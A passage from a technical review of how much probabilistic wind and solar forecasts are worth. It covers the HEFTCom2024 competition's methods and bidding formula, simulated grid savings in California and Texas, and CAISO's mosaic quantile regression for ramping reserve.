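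SVK then added the wind and solar quantiles together, with a small adjustment for the correlation between the two. If one weather forecast failed to arrive, the team filled the gap with predictions from the other models. In the team's own account, *The HEFTCom2024 winning model*, Olauson, Viotti and Huss (2026) attribute its success to separate wind and solar models, three sets of weather data, good handling of the cable fault and no missed submissions.

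The third weather forecast came from the Norwegian Meteorological Institute, whose ensemble covers a limited area in more detail. In SVK's tests on 2023 data, it reduced the pinball loss by 8%. GEB combined only the two forecasts the organisers supplied. In a rerun of the competition period, combining them improved the wind score by 6% over the German forecast alone, but the solar score by only 0.4%. Pu and colleagues suggest that the two sources helped more for wind because they covered different grid points around Hornsea 1, while their solar grids were identical.

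That fits the Belgian offshore results, where extra weather forecasts mattered more than the choice of statistical method. But UI BUD came second using only the organisers' weather data, so a good result didn't require extra forecasts.

Rnt, which placed third, was the only team in the top ten that didn't use tree-based models. It trained its own machine-learned weather models on weather station, radar and satellite observations and conventional weather analyses. It then fed the models' internal representation of the weather, rather than a finished forecast, into neural networks that predicted wind and solar output. The result is encouraging for machine-learned weather models because Rnt was tested on metered wind output under live conditions, but it's unclear from one team's result how much the weather models contributed.

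Otherwise, the methods had little to do with the ranking. Most teams, whatever their rank, used boosted trees, combined several models and tuned the settings. The better teams differed in details, such as choosing inputs by testing them on held-out data rather than by looking at plots. Nine of the top ten also forecast wind and solar separately.

GEB also had to correct for growth in solar capacity, from 2,609 MW in the training data to 2,741 MW when the competition started. Its original models underestimated output on sunny days. The team refitted a simple correction to the latest output every day, which reduced the solar pinball loss by 10% in the rerun. According to Pu and colleagues, scaling the forecasts by the growth in capacity would be less reliable because the capacity records are imperfect and the growth was uneven across the region.

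The scoring gave teams little incentive to model how wind and solar errors combine. GEB estimated a full distribution for each source from 101 quantiles and calculated the distribution of the sum, assuming independent errors, instead of adding the quantiles. This required 808 models and improved the pinball loss by less than 1%. The gain was small partly because pinball loss only lightly penalizes a distribution that is too wide. As with the two wind farms in the last section, adding the quantiles of independent, equally large errors makes the distribution 41% too wide but increases the average pinball loss over the nine levels by only about 3%.

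### How reliable the ranking is

After the first month, few teams were more than two places from their final position. BridgeForCast was 13th at that point but finished fifth, with the best score of any team over the last two months. If the competition had started a month later, SVK might not have won.

Live scores also include mistakes that a backtest wouldn't. SVK scored badly in early May because of human error. Another team, ProbProfit, submitted one wildly wrong 40% quantile for a single half-hour, which raised its average pinball loss for the competition from 29.47 MWh, around the middle of the finishers, to 2.6 billion MWh.

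GEB's results allow a rare direct comparison of live and retrospective scores. The team's pinball loss was 25.16 MWh in the live competition and 24.29 MWh, about 3% lower, when it reran its final method on the same three months. The live loss was higher because the team was still developing the method during the competition. Backtests of methods tuned with hindsight probably have a similar advantage, and many published differences between methods are no larger than 3%.

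### The revenue formula and the best bid

In the trading track, each team acted as the owner of the portfolio. Suppose the owner sells x in the day-ahead auction at the price D, the portfolio produces y, and the published imbalance price is S. The organisers calculated the revenue for each half-hour as

revenue = x × D + (y − x) × [S − 0.07 × (y − x)].

Britain settles surpluses and deficits at the same price, so, as an earlier section explained, an owner who can't affect that price should sell as much or as little as the rules allow. The term with 0.07 prevents this by lowering the imbalance price by 7 pence for every MWh of the owner's surplus and raising it by 7 pence for every MWh of deficit. The organisers estimated the 0.07 by a regression on recent British data.

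To find the best bid, write z for the surplus, y − x. The revenue becomes

revenue = y × D + z × (S − D) − 0.07 × z².

The first term doesn't depend on the bid. The rest is greatest when its slope, (S − D) − 0.14 × z, is zero, so

best surplus = (S − D) ÷ 0.14, and best x = y − (S − D) ÷ 0.14.

If the imbalance price is above the day-ahead price, the owner should sell less than the portfolio will produce. For example, with an output of 600 MWh, a day-ahead price of £60/MWh and an imbalance price of £74/MWh, the best surplus is 14 ÷ 0.14 = 100 MWh, so the owner should sell 500 MWh.

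| Sold day-ahead | Day-ahead revenue | Imbalance and its price | Total revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 MWh | £24,000 | 200 MWh surplus at £60 | £36,000 |
| 500 MWh | £30,000 | 100 MWh surplus at £67 | £36,700 |
| 600 MWh | £36,000 | None | £36,000 |
| 700 MWh | £42,000 | 100 MWh deficit at £81 | £33,900 |

In one passage, Browell and colleagues say the best imbalance lies in the opposite direction to the price spread, S − D. This contradicts their equation for the best bid, which agrees with the derivation above. Pu and colleagues independently derived the same bid.

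Nobody knows y, D or S when bidding closes. Because the revenue is quadratic in x, the bid with the highest expected revenue depends only on averages:

best x = expected output − (expected S − D) ÷ 0.14.

So an entrant needed only the mean output and the mean price spread for each half-hour. The earlier bidding rule, for markets with separate surplus and deficit prices, used a quantile of output instead. HEFTCom2024 required probabilistic forecasts in one track, but revenues in its trading track measure only the value of an accurate central forecast.

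Bidding the mean should in principle earn more than bidding the median here. Pu and colleagues tested this by training a model on squared error, which the mean minimises. Bidding the model's forecast earned £87.63m in the rerun, against £87.62m for the median. On a six-month test in 2023, the gain was larger but still only 0.1%.

### What a megawatt-hour of accuracy earned

Browell and colleagues fitted a straight line to the teams' scores and revenues. Each extra MWh of pinball loss was associated with £0.18m less revenue over the three months, with a 95% confidence interval of £0.11m to £0.25m. The leading teams scored around 25 MWh, so a forecast 10% better than theirs would have earned about £0.45m more, or half a percent of revenue.

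Much of this slope follows from the revenue formula. An error of e MWh costs 0.07 × e² pounds through the price response alone. If the error in every half-hour followed the same normal distribution, raising the pinball loss from 24.5 to 25.5 MWh would cost about £0.16m over the competition. The extra revenue from a better forecast therefore depends largely on the organisers' choice of 0.07, and would have been considerably smaller with half that value.

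The fitted line also depends on which teams are included. Browell and colleagues left out teams with a pinball loss above 31 MWh and one outlier, the LSEG Power Team, which came sixth in forecasting but earned only £85.71m, about £2.2m below the line. Refitting the line to the published scores with this team included gives a loss of £0.16m per MWh, with an interval from a loss of £0.34m to a gain of £0.02m. The estimate hardly changes, but the evidence for it is much weaker because the interval now includes zero. There may be a good reason to exclude the team, such as a fault in its bidding software. But the competition was meant to study how well forecasts turn into revenue, so a team that forecast well and earned less than expected is relevant evidence.

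Teams that forecast well may also trade well, so a line fitted to 13 teams' results can't separate the effects of the two skills. SVK came first in both tracks, and Olauson and colleagues say that its revenue was higher than expected from its forecast score.

A perfect point forecast of output would have earned £92.0m, a little over £3m more than SVK earned. That figure is the value of all the output at the day-ahead price. Better accuracy could therefore have raised the winner's revenue by at most about 3.5%, and no forecaster will ever achieve that full gain. Perfect decisions, which also require knowing both prices in advance, would have earned £105.2m.

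### Bidding away from the forecast

The £13.2m difference between those two figures comes entirely from the price spread. It implies a typical spread of about £29 per MWh, more than half the average price at which the leading teams sold their power. An owner who could predict the spread would earn far more from doing so than from improving their wind forecasts.

Hardly anyone can predict the spread well. Pu and colleagues tried four standard time-series models, and the best earned 0.16% more than bidding the median. They did better with a simpler method, averaging the spread for each half-hour of the day over the previous two months and putting the result into the formula for the best bid. In the rerun, this raised revenue by 0.43%, from £87.62m to £88.00m. Averaging works because the spread has a weak daily pattern under a lot of noise, and the time-series models fitted the noise.

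Their derivation also shows that the loss depends on the combined effect of errors in the two forecasts. An error of 100 MWh in the output forecast costs £700, and so does an error of £14 in the spread forecast. Together they cost £2,800 if they push the bid in the same direction, but nothing if they push it in opposite directions, because they cancel. Pu and colleagues used this result to train a neural network directly on trading losses, a form of the decision-focused learning described earlier. The network earned £88.12m in the rerun, £0.12m more than the averaging method.

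In the live competition, SVK, GEB and Ihubex each earned over £500,000 more than they would have by bidding their median forecast. No other team gained more than about £150,000 this way. On the fitted line, a gain of £500,000 corresponds to a forecast improvement of more than 10%. SVK calculated the best bid for each past half-hour and trained boosted trees to predict that bid directly from the team's output forecasts, the calendar and average prices. Ihubex forecast the prices with several models and applied rules of thumb to limit its risk.

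SVK adjusted its bids in the right direction 56.0% of the time, and Ihubex 57.5%. Three months is a short time to tell such small edges from luck. GEB's results give an idea of the noise in revenue. The team earned £88.18m live, although it started bidding strategically only partway through. The rerun, with better forecasts and strategic bids throughout, earned £0.18m less. That difference is as large as the fitted value of a 1 MWh change in pinball loss.

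Strategic bidding also carries risk. Most strategic bidders sold slightly more than the portfolio produced, so on average they had to buy energy back. This usually costs a little less than the day-ahead price, but far more when the whole country is short of power. In its worst 5% of half-hours, Ihubex lost an average of £5,518. The organisers' stronger reference sold 4% less than it produced, lost £3,431 on the same measure, and still earned £0.3m more than Ihubex overall. Across all the teams, those that took more risk generally earned less.

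Rnt took a different approach and earned the second-highest revenue. It mostly bid its median forecast, but its errors were less correlated with the price spread than other teams' errors. When many owners make the same forecast error, as in the earlier example of a late storm, they have to buy when the imbalance price is high. An owner whose errors differ from theirs is less often short at those times. An owner may therefore gain from an unusual weather model even if it is no more accurate on average, although the advantage would shrink if many others adopted the same model.

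### How far the results apply

HEFTCom2024 covered one spring, one wind farm and one region's solar panels. The cable fault reduced the wind farm's share of the uncertainty and helped teams that followed the market notices. The ranking and the value of accuracy might have been different in a stormy winter with an intact cable.

The trading rules also left out the markets that open after the day-ahead auction. A real owner can trade again on the day of delivery as forecasts improve, and so correct part of an error before paying the imbalance price. The competition therefore probably overstates the value of day-ahead accuracy for an owner with a good trading desk.

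The price response may bias the results in the other direction. Real imbalance prices rise steeply when the country is already short of power, so a deficit of 200 MWh on a bad evening can cost much more than it would under the competition's formula. The competition may therefore have underestimated the damage from the few largest errors, which matter most to the grid operator and to an owner at risk of bankruptcy.

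HEFTCom2024 scored forecasts only between the 10% and 90% quantiles, whereas the 2014 competition scored them from 1% to 99%. California buys reserve up to the 97.5th percentile, which a team could have won HEFTCom2024 without being able to estimate. The competition therefore provides good evidence on how to forecast the middle of the distribution a day ahead, but none on the extremes that set reserve requirements.

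Also, the revenue goes to the owner of the wind and solar farms and isn't a saving for the grid. Strategic bidding sometimes helps the operator, because an owner who plans a surplus when the imbalance price is likely to be high usually delivers extra energy when the country is short of it. But the competition didn't track the operator's costs, so its results can't be used to measure that benefit.

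### Competitions since 2024

No competition in 2025 or 2026 appears to have again combined live wind and solar forecasting with trading. The Polytechnic of Porto ran one in 2025 on the electricity use of individual buildings. Entrants in the Energy Analytics Challenge of IISE, an engineering society, make short-term forecasts of power cuts in extreme weather and estimate their uncertainty. *Predict+Optimize problem in renewable energy scheduling* (2025) is closer in subject, but it compares entries from an earlier contest, in which 49 participants forecast renewable output and demand and then used those forecasts to minimise energy costs.

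Browell and colleagues would like future competitions to include same-day forecasts, forecasts several days to weeks ahead, and more grid-management decisions. They also mention platforms that continuously evaluate and pay for forecasts, such as Predico, run by the Belgian grid operator Elia. A permanent platform could collect live forecasts over several winters, which a three-month competition can't, and it wouldn't depend on volunteers submitting entries every morning for 90 days.

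## Simulated grid operation: what better forecasts save on paper

HEFTCom2024 didn't track the grid operator's costs. Researchers estimate them with production cost simulation, in which they run a computer model of a power system twice, with the same weather, demand and power stations but different forecasts, and compare the results.

### Running the same day twice

A simulated day starts with the day-ahead forecast. Software uses it to choose the cheapest set of stations to start, within the limits of the power lines and the stations' ramping speeds. As the simulated hours pass, the software receives newer forecasts and can start fast gas turbines. Finally, it sets every station's output, usually every five minutes, to meet the actual net load.

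The researcher adds up fuel and start-up costs, charges an assumed price for demand or reserve that the stations couldn't supply, and may also record how much wind and solar power the simulated grid curtailed. A bad forecast raises costs because the wrong stations are ready. If too few are ready, the grid runs expensive turbines or leaves demand unserved. If too many are ready, it burns fuel to keep stations running at low output and wastes wind or sunlight.

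Most of the total cost is fuel that the stations would burn regardless of the forecast, so savings look small as a percentage. Johns Hopkins University's *Coordinated Ramping Product and Regulation Reserve Procurements in CAISO and MISO* (2022) adds a third run with a perfect forecast and subtracts its cost from the other two. If a normal run costs $100m and the perfect one $90m, uncertainty costs $10m. A better forecast that saves $1m then cuts the total by 1% but the cost of uncertainty by 10%.

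### Fixed reserve, variable reserve and many scenarios

A forecast can affect simulated decisions in several ways. Suppose the stations already running can supply 1,100 MW, and an operator has to decide tonight whether to start a slow 200 MW station for one hour tomorrow. Unserved demand costs £4,000 per MWh. The single forecast of net load is 1,000 MW for both a clear day and a cloudy day. The clear day has a 2% chance of 1,150 MW, while the cloudy day has a 15% chance of 1,150 MW and a 5% chance of 1,250 MW.

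| Method | Starts the station | Expected cost over both days if a start costs £20,000 | If a start costs £100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single forecast, no reserve | Never | £64,000 | £64,000 |
| Fixed reserve of 150 MW | Both days | £40,000 | £200,000 |
| Reserve up to the 97.5% quantile of net load | Cloudy day | £24,000 | £104,000 |
| Stochastic unit commitment | Cloudy day, if a start costs £20,000 | £24,000 | £64,000 |

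The fixed rule wastes a start on the clear day. The variable rule avoids that, but it still starts the station on the cloudy day when a start costs more than the expected shortage. Stochastic unit commitment instead compares the costs directly, by choosing the stations that minimise

start-up cost + sum over scenarios of (probability × (fuel cost + cost of unserved demand)).

The software makes one decision about which slow stations to start, and then lets the output of each station differ between scenarios.

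Hobbs, Krishnan and colleagues (2022), in *How Can Probabilistic Solar Power Forecasts Be Used to Lower Costs*, describe five uses for probabilistic forecasts, of which stochastic unit commitment is the most ambitious:

1. **Control-room awareness.** Staff see the range of possible output and alerts about steep ramps, and adjust schedules by hand.
2. **Owners' risk.** A solar or wind owner decides how much to sell, which financial hedges to buy, and whether to keep a battery charged.
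3. **Reserve requirements.** The operator buys more reserve when the forecast is uncertain and less when it isn't.
4. **Feasibility checks.** The market software must find a schedule that could also cope with a few other net load scenarios, but it ignores how likely or expensive they are.
5. **Stochastic optimisation.** The software weighs each scenario by its probability and cost.

North American operators already do the first four to some extent. The last two also deal with where reserve is located. A market that buys the cheapest reserve tends to buy it behind congested power lines, because stations there can't sell much energy and so lose little by holding capacity back. Operators can use scenarios that include the network to check in advance whether they could deliver that reserve.

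Stochastic optimisation remains rare because the problem grows exponentially with the number of uncertain quantities and decision stages. It also needs probabilities for extreme events, which are hard to estimate, and market participants already complain that the software is opaque. Hobbs and colleagues suggest that operators compromise by adding a few critical scenarios and keeping a smaller conventional reserve. They also point out that if traders have good probabilistic forecasts, private trading can in theory correct many of the errors of a market that plans for a single forecast.

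### California: ramping requirements from solar forecasts

Hobbs and colleagues, from Johns Hopkins University, the National Renewable Energy Laboratory, IBM and the University of Texas at Dallas, tested the third use on California's flexible ramping product. CAISO buys this capacity in one fifteen-minute interval so that stations can change their output fast enough in the next. In the simulation,

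upward requirement = upper limit for net load in the next interval − expected net load now.

If net load is 20,000 MW now and is expected to be 20,500 MW next, with an upper limit of 20,900 MW, the requirement is 900 MW. The expected rise accounts for 500 MW and uncertainty for the other 400 MW. CAISO's rule at the time based the uncertain part on the forecast errors of the previous few weeks, so it was nearly the same on cloudy and clear days in the same week. The researchers replaced it in three steps.

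IBM extended its Watt-Sun system for forecasting sunlight from single values to quantiles. The system blends several weather models with satellite images of clouds and weights the models differently depending on the weather. In a test at Chicago, its CRPS was nearly half that of a persistence forecast, which repeated the previous day's sunlight. A smarter persistence forecast would have achieved about 12 percentage points of that gain.

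One method sets ramping requirements from the ramp errors on past days with similar solar forecasts, including similar prediction interval widths. For February 2020, it lowered the median upward requirement in six of the eight hours tested, by up to 50%, and reliability was at least as good in six of the eight.

The second method is quantile regression on the width of the solar prediction interval and on how far the sunlight forecast is from both darkness and a clear sky. The team fitted it to only 30 days at a time, which gives 120 errors for each hour of the day, with about three above the 97.5% quantile. They therefore estimated the 50% and 90% quantiles and extrapolated to the 97.5% quantile by assuming a bell curve. If the first two quantiles are 0 and 200 MW, the 97.5% quantile is about 306 MW. This makes the estimate less noisy, but too low if extreme errors are more common than a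 bell curve implies.

For the noon hour in March 2020, one version reduced unneeded capacity by 20% and the frequency of shortages from 7.5% to 4%, or from about nine intervals to five. Hobbs and colleagues picked this version from sixteen they plotted for that month, and it didn't do better in every month and hour. Johns Hopkins University also reports a similar but unsuccessful attempt to improve the day-ahead requirement for regulation, the reserve that corrects imbalances within minutes.

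The team put the requirements from the first method into a model of the western American grid with 1,820 buses (connection points), 3,787 generators and 3,053 lines. They modelled the network in detail only inside California. Each simulated day took about 24 hours to compute, so they simulated only eight days from March 2020.

| | 16–20 March | 23–25 March |
|---|---|---|
| Production cost with CAISO's rule | $66.9m | $39.7m |
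| Saving with solar-based requirements | $332,000 (0.5%) | $97,000 (0.2%) |
| Production cost with a perfect forecast | $52.3m | $33.9m |
| Cost of buying ramping capacity, CAISO's rule | $76,000 | $60,000 |
| Cost of buying ramping capacity, solar-based | $68,000 | $29,000 |

Overall, the new requirements reduced production costs by 0.4% and ramping purchases by about 30%. Uncertainty cost $20.4m compared with the perfect forecast, and the new requirements removed about 2% of that. Hobbs and colleagues warn that the $20.4m gap is probably much larger than usual.

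The saving came from running expensive stations less. On 12 and 13 March, for example, one gas turbine ran for all four morning and evening peaks under the old rule but for only one under the new rule. On 19 and 20 March, combined-cycle gas plants and steam plants produced more under the new rule, and gas turbines and hydroelectric dams produced less. But according to the project's description, hydro output follows historical records, so it isn't clear why it changed.

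Eight days are too few to establish a 0.4% saving. Johns Hopkins University reports daily generation costs for the first five, and the new requirements raised costs on two of those days. The requirements saved $256,000 on 20 March but added $20,000 in total over the other four days. The daily figures add up to a saving of $236,000, not the $332,000 in the summary, perhaps because the two tables count different costs.

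The project's estimates of annual savings therefore vary widely. Hobbs and colleagues extrapolate the savings from eight days to about $20m a year in production costs, or $30m if they apply the percentage saving to a year's costs. For a much smaller 118-bus test system, Johns Hopkins University scales up the savings from three weeks in March to about $8m a year. *Using probabilistic solar power forecasts to inform flexible ramp product procurement*, also using a 118-bus system, reports a 2% saving and equates it to over $100m a year for a system of California's size. The percentage saving on Hobbs and colleagues' larger grid was a fifth of that. A large grid usually has more power stations that can change their output, so a ramping requirement forces fewer expensive changes.

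### Texas: less reserve, slightly higher cost

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), the state's main grid operator, buys non-spinning reserve, mostly from stations that are off but can start within 30 minutes. At the time of the study, it set the requirements a year ahead from past net load errors, using the same month in the previous three years and a percentile between 70 and 95. Jascourt, Doubleday and colleagues (2023), in *Solar Uncertainty Management and Mitigation for Exceptional Reliability in Grid Operations*, kept this procedure but let the percentile vary with the uncertainty of the latest net load forecast:

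percentile = lowest + (highest − lowest) × (uncertainty now − minimum) ÷ (maximum − minimum).

Updating the requirement daily reduced the average reserve by 21%, from 2,354 to 1,857 MW, and updating it hourly reduced the average by 51%, to 1,165 MW.

The team then simulated the day-ahead, hourly and five-minute decisions on an artificial network laid out like the Texas grid. They charged $9,000 per MWh for unserved demand and $5,500 per MWh for a shortage of regulation. These are the costs in thousands of dollars, apparently for a single day.

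| | No non-spinning reserve | ERCOT's rule | Variable rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production | 21,141 | 21,221 | 21,310 |
| Starting and stopping stations | 64 | 76 | 91 |
| Penalty for reserve shortage | 0 | 95 | 33 |
| Total | 21,205 | 21,392 | 21,434 |

The variable rule cost 0.2% more than ERCOT's, although the project's summary claims economic savings. It required less reserve in most hours, but the requirement varied so much that about 60 small gas units had to start and stop to follow it. The rule also kept more capacity running, which raised production costs, but it cut the regulation shortage by about two-thirds.

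The ranking depends on the assumed penalty of $5,500 per MWh. The variable rule saved $62,000 in penalties but spent $104,000 more on running and starting stations. If the schedules stayed the same, it would be cheaper overall with a penalty above about $9,300 per MWh, which is close to the $9,000 that the team charged for unserved demand.

Holding no non-spinning reserve cost the least, and no customer lost power in any of the three cases. Operators hold this reserve partly in case power stations fail, but the simulation as described included forecast errors and no failures, so it could measure the cost of the reserve but not most of its benefit. The data were from 2017 and 2018, when Texas had less than 2 GW of solar capacity, so the test provides little evidence about the value of solar forecasts now.

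### Stochastic unit commitment on a cloudy day

In another part of the project, Jascourt and colleagues simulated a grid with a high share of solar, where batteries could store solar power and solar plants could provide reserve. They compared a schedule based on a single forecast with one based on 31 solar scenarios. Their most detailed example is 15 March, a cloudy day when the single forecast was 3 to 5 GW too high.

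With the single forecast, the batteries began charging as planned, but the expected sunlight didn't arrive. Coal and gas stations meant to hold reserve had to supply the power, leaving the grid short of reserve and unable to meet some demand. With the scenarios, the software kept more gas stations running. Thermal stations cost 3.8% more to run, but only 1.5% of the day's spinning reserve (spare capacity on stations already running) was missing.

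That extra cost protected against a shortage, so whether it was worthwhile depends on the price of unserved demand and reserve. However, just before noon, solar output fell below the lowest of the 31 scenarios, and the grid ran short of reserve.

The single-forecast schedule probably looks worse in the simulation than it would in a real control room. Jascourt and colleagues note that their simulation could not start more stations during the day or take emergency actions, such as telling the batteries to stop charging. Real operators would have fixed part of the problem, so the simulation overstates the benefit of planning for it a day ahead.

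On a second day, 15 April, the skies were clear and the hourly forecast was almost perfect, but the grid still ran short of reserve and power during the morning ramp. If solar output rises from 4 to 7 GW within an hour, an hourly forecast of 5.5 GW is too high for the first half hour and too low for the second. Scenarios with hourly steps have the same flaw, however accurate they are.

Jascourt and colleagues also tested a stochastic schedule with an added penalty for the worst outcomes. It cost 0.3% more than the ordinary stochastic schedule on a day when the forecast was too low. An earlier variant had reduced reserve at night, when there was no solar uncertainty to manage, because that was the cheapest way to satisfy the formula. The team recommends the ordinary version.

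*Solar Uncertainty Management and Mitigation for Exceptional Reliability in Grid Operations* (Hodge, 2022), a set of slides about the same project, reports ERCOT's own estimate for the real Texas system. ERCOT expected to save $6m to $7m by using the new solar forecast to calculate regulation reserve, but the slide doesn't give the period or show the calculation. According to the slide, the saving comes from forecasting in five-minute steps for the first two hours instead of hourly steps, so the figure is evidence for the value of finer time resolution, not of probabilistic forecasts.

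### Whether returns diminish

Neither project tested whether each improvement in accuracy saves less money than the one before, which would require improving a forecast in equal steps and recording the cost after each. The Texas study did something similar with megawatts of reserve instead of cost, using forecasts issued a week, a day and an hour ahead.

| Forecast issued | Mean absolute error (normalised) | Average pinball loss (normalised) | Average reserve |
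|---|---|---|---|
| A week ahead | 4.05% | 1.52% | 2,026 MW |
| A day ahead | 2.37% | 0.94% | 1,857 MW |
| An hour ahead | 1.55% | 0.67% | 1,165 MW |

Shortening the forecast horizon from a week to a day cut the pinball loss by 0.58 points and the reserve by 169 MW. Shortening it from a day to an hour cut the loss by only 0.27 points but the reserve by 692 MW, which is about nine times as much reserve per point of loss.

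The reserve fell because the new forecasts changed the percentile of past errors used to set it, which could drop as low as 70. All three versions used the same past errors, from forecasts made three hours ahead, so smaller errors did not reduce the reserve directly. At the 70th percentile of absolute error, if errors are equally likely in both directions, net load exceeds its forecast by more than the reserve and regulation combined in about 15% of hours. Part of the reduction may therefore come from accepting more risk. Jascourt and colleagues report the reserve in megawatts but, unlike the California study, not how often it was too small. An hour ahead is also too late to start a slow power station, so the last 692 MW may save less money than expected for a reduction of that size.

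Whether returns diminish depends on how the cost of an error grows with its size. In the earlier reserve example, with fixed prices for reserve and shortfalls, the cost is proportional to the standard deviation of the error, so each megawatt of improvement is worth the same. On a real grid, operators use the cheapest flexible stations first, so larger errors cost more per megawatt. If the cost rises with the square of the error, reducing the error from 5% to 4% saves 36% of the cost at 5%, while reducing it from 2% to 1% saves only 12% of that same cost. Diminishing returns are therefore likely when errors are already small, but the Texas figures aren't enough to confirm this.

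### Training forecasts on simulated dispatch costs

Value-oriented training adjusts a forecast to lower the cost of a decision, so it needs a simulated grid to calculate that cost. *Structured Differentiable Optimization for Efficient Decision-focused Learning in Power Systems* (2026) lists earlier studies of this kind, several of which used networks of only 6 or 14 buses. Later studies have applied the idea to larger decisions. For example, *Value-Oriented Forecast Combinations for Unit Commitment* (2025) combines several forecasts for decisions about starting up power stations, and *Decision-Focused Scenario Generation and Selection for Efficient and Robust Grid Dispatch* (2026) chooses scenarios for dispatch.

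*The Operational Value of Spatial Dependence in Renewable Forecast Scenarios* (2026) isolates the effect of the training goal. It simulates dispatch, the setting of station output, for a single period. For each zone, the operator schedules

renewable output = forecast mean − 1 × forecast standard deviation.

One version of the forecast is trained to minimise the energy score. A second is trained to minimise the cost of dispatch plus a penalty for the difference between scheduled and actual output, with shortfalls costing much more than surpluses. The grid, the share of renewables and the ensemble stay the same, so any difference in cost comes from the training. A third version minimises cost + λ × energy score, and varying λ shows how much accuracy is lost for each saving.

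A weakness of this design is that the safety margin is always one standard deviation. If errors follow a bell curve, that schedule is the 16% quantile, which by the earlier bidding rule is best only if a shortfall costs about 5.3 times as much as a surplus. Suppose a shortfall costs £200 per MWh, a surplus £10, and the true standard deviation is 100 MW. With an accurate forecast, the expected imbalance cost is £2,750 an hour. A margin of 1.67 standard deviations would reduce it to £2,084.

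A forecast trained to minimize cost can achieve the same 24% saving by exaggerating its standard deviation to 167 MW, which makes its energy score worse. But an operator could save as much by keeping the accurate forecast and changing the margin. To measure what cost training adds, a researcher would have to compare it with the accurate forecast at its best margin. The single period also leaves out start-ups and ramps, which produced the California savings.

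### What distorts simulated savings

The simulation's baseline was CAISO's old requirement, which ignored the weather, so almost any method that distinguished cloudy days from clear ones should have beaten it. When Hobbs and colleagues published, CAISO was already planning to replace that requirement with quantile regression on demand, wind and solar forecasts. An operator that has made this change would save less from adding solar prediction intervals than the simulation implies. A fair test would include a third run with CAISO's planned rule.

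The simulated operators follow their software exactly, while real ones add capacity by hand when they distrust a forecast. Because the simulations omit these additions and their cost, the old rule looks less reliable but also cheaper than it is in practice. The two errors push the estimated saving in opposite directions, and neither project measured them.

Unit commitment software usually stops once it has proved that its schedule costs no more than a small margin, such as 0.1%, above the cheapest one. Two runs with identical forecasts can therefore give slightly different costs. The savings on the large western grid and the extra cost of the variable reserve rule in Texas were between 0.2% and 0.5%, not far above that margin, so a convincing result needs many simulated days.

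Simulating more days would also include rare events. Most of the value of reserve comes from a few bad evenings a year, and eight days in March are unlikely to include one. If one occurs, the result depends mostly on the assumed price of unserved demand. At the $6,500 per MWh that Johns Hopkins University used on its 118-bus system, a 100 MW shortage lasting one hour costs $650,000, more than the total saving over the eight days on the large grid.

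In *Operational Probabilistic Tools for Solar Uncertainty*, Tuohy (2022) compares several ways to set reserves from scenarios and notes that the best choice depends on the region. Forecast errors cost less to correct on a grid with many batteries or dams than on one with mostly slow coal stations. The California percentages are therefore a poor guide for other grids, and even for California after several years of new solar farms and batteries.

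## Records of a system in use: California's ramping requirements

Hobbs and colleagues simulated a replacement for the rule that CAISO used to set its ramping requirements. CAISO brought in a replacement of its own on 1 February 2023 and has used it to buy capacity in its market ever since. CAISO's Department of Market Monitoring, which checks how well the markets work, has calculated what the old rule would have required in the same hours, so the two methods can be compared on live forecasts.

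### What the ramping product covers

On the day itself, CAISO runs one market every fifteen minutes and another every five. Both serve the Western Energy Imbalance Market, which links 23 balancing areas, the parts of the western grid whose operators each keep their own supply and demand matched. A run of the fifteen-minute market sets output for one interval and makes a provisional forecast of net load for the next. The five-minute market reaches that next interval 45 to 55 minutes later, and by then the forecast has usually changed. CAISO calls the change "uncertainty":

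uncertainty = net load forecast in the five-minute market − provisional forecast in the fifteen-minute market.

Suppose the provisional forecast is 25,000 MW and the three five-minute forecasts for the same quarter-hour are 25,200, 25,600 and 25,400 MW. The upward uncertainty is 600 MW, the largest of the three differences.

CAISO introduced the flexible ramping product on 1 November 2016, according to CAISO's *Flexible Ramping Product*. It pays power stations, batteries and dams to keep enough room to raise or lower their output if the forecast changes. A second, much smaller requirement covers changes between consecutive five-minute runs. The upward and downward requirements should each cover the uncertainty 97.5% of the time. The market can buy less than the requirement if the capacity would cost more than the expected cost of running short.

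This capacity is cheap. In 2025 the market paid $4.1m for it across the whole region, according to the *2025 Annual Report on Market Issues and Performance* (CAISO Department of Market Monitoring, 2026). That is roughly 16 cents for each megawatt held for an hour, based on average requirements in the fifteen-minute market. Batteries and dams provided 87% of the upward capacity, and they probably often have spare capacity that costs nothing to hold.

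### From past errors to the day's forecast

Until February 2023, CAISO used the histogram method. For a weekday, it collected the uncertainty at the same hour on the previous 40 weekdays, and for a weekend day, on the previous 20 weekend days. The upward requirement was the 97.5th percentile of these values and the downward requirement was the 2.5th.

The new method, mosaic quantile regression, makes the requirement depend on the latest forecasts of demand, wind and solar. Jeong (2023), in *Review of mosaic quantile regression for estimating net load uncertainty*, a study for the Department of Market Monitoring, describes the procedure. For an upward requirement, CAISO takes the same hour from the past 180 days and follows these steps:

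1. Fit three quantile regressions of the form error = a × forecast² + b × forecast + c, one each for demand, wind and solar. The demand regression targets the 97.5th percentile of its errors. The wind and solar regressions target the 2.5th, because the grid runs short when wind and solar output is lower than forecast.
2. Put the forecasts for each past interval into the three regressions and combine the results into one number, the mosaic variable.
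3. Fit a fourth quantile regression that predicts the 97.5th percentile of net load uncertainty from the mosaic variable and its square.
4. Calculate the mosaic variable from the latest forecasts and put it into the fourth regression.

CAISO (2024) gives the formula for the mosaic variable in its market manual:

mosaic = net load percentile + (demand regression − demand percentile) − (wind regression − wind percentile) − (solar regression − solar percentile).

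The percentiles come from past errors alone, as in the histogram method. Suppose they are 1,500 MW for net load, 800 for demand, −500 for wind and −650 for solar, and that today's regressions give 900 for demand, −700 for wind and −600 for solar. The mosaic variable is 1,500 + 100 + 200 − 50 = 1,750 MW. If the fourth regression is 400 + 0.7 × the mosaic variable, the requirement is 1,625 MW.

CAISO then caps the result at the lower of two 99th percentiles of past uncertainty. One covers the same hour over 180 days, and the other covers the most uncertain hour of the day over 90 days. If the regression gives a negative upward requirement, CAISO sets the requirement close to zero.

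### The 2023 review

Jeong compared the two methods from February to September 2023, giving both the same 180 days of data. The results below are for the upward requirement in the fifteen-minute market, for all the areas that pooled their capacity. The last row in each group is calculated from the published figures, as explained below.

| | Mosaic | Histogram |
|---|---|---|
| **All hours** | | |
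| Average requirement | 1,367 MW | 1,510 MW |
| Coverage | 96% | 97% |
| Average size of a miss | 320 MW | 310 MW |
| Pinball loss, apart from a constant | 47 MW | 47 MW |
| **Evening, 16:00 to 21:00** | | |
| Average requirement | 1,765 MW | 1,801 MW |
| Coverage | 95% | 96% |
| Average size of a miss | 424 MW | 375 MW |
| Pinball loss, apart from a constant | 65 MW | 60 MW |

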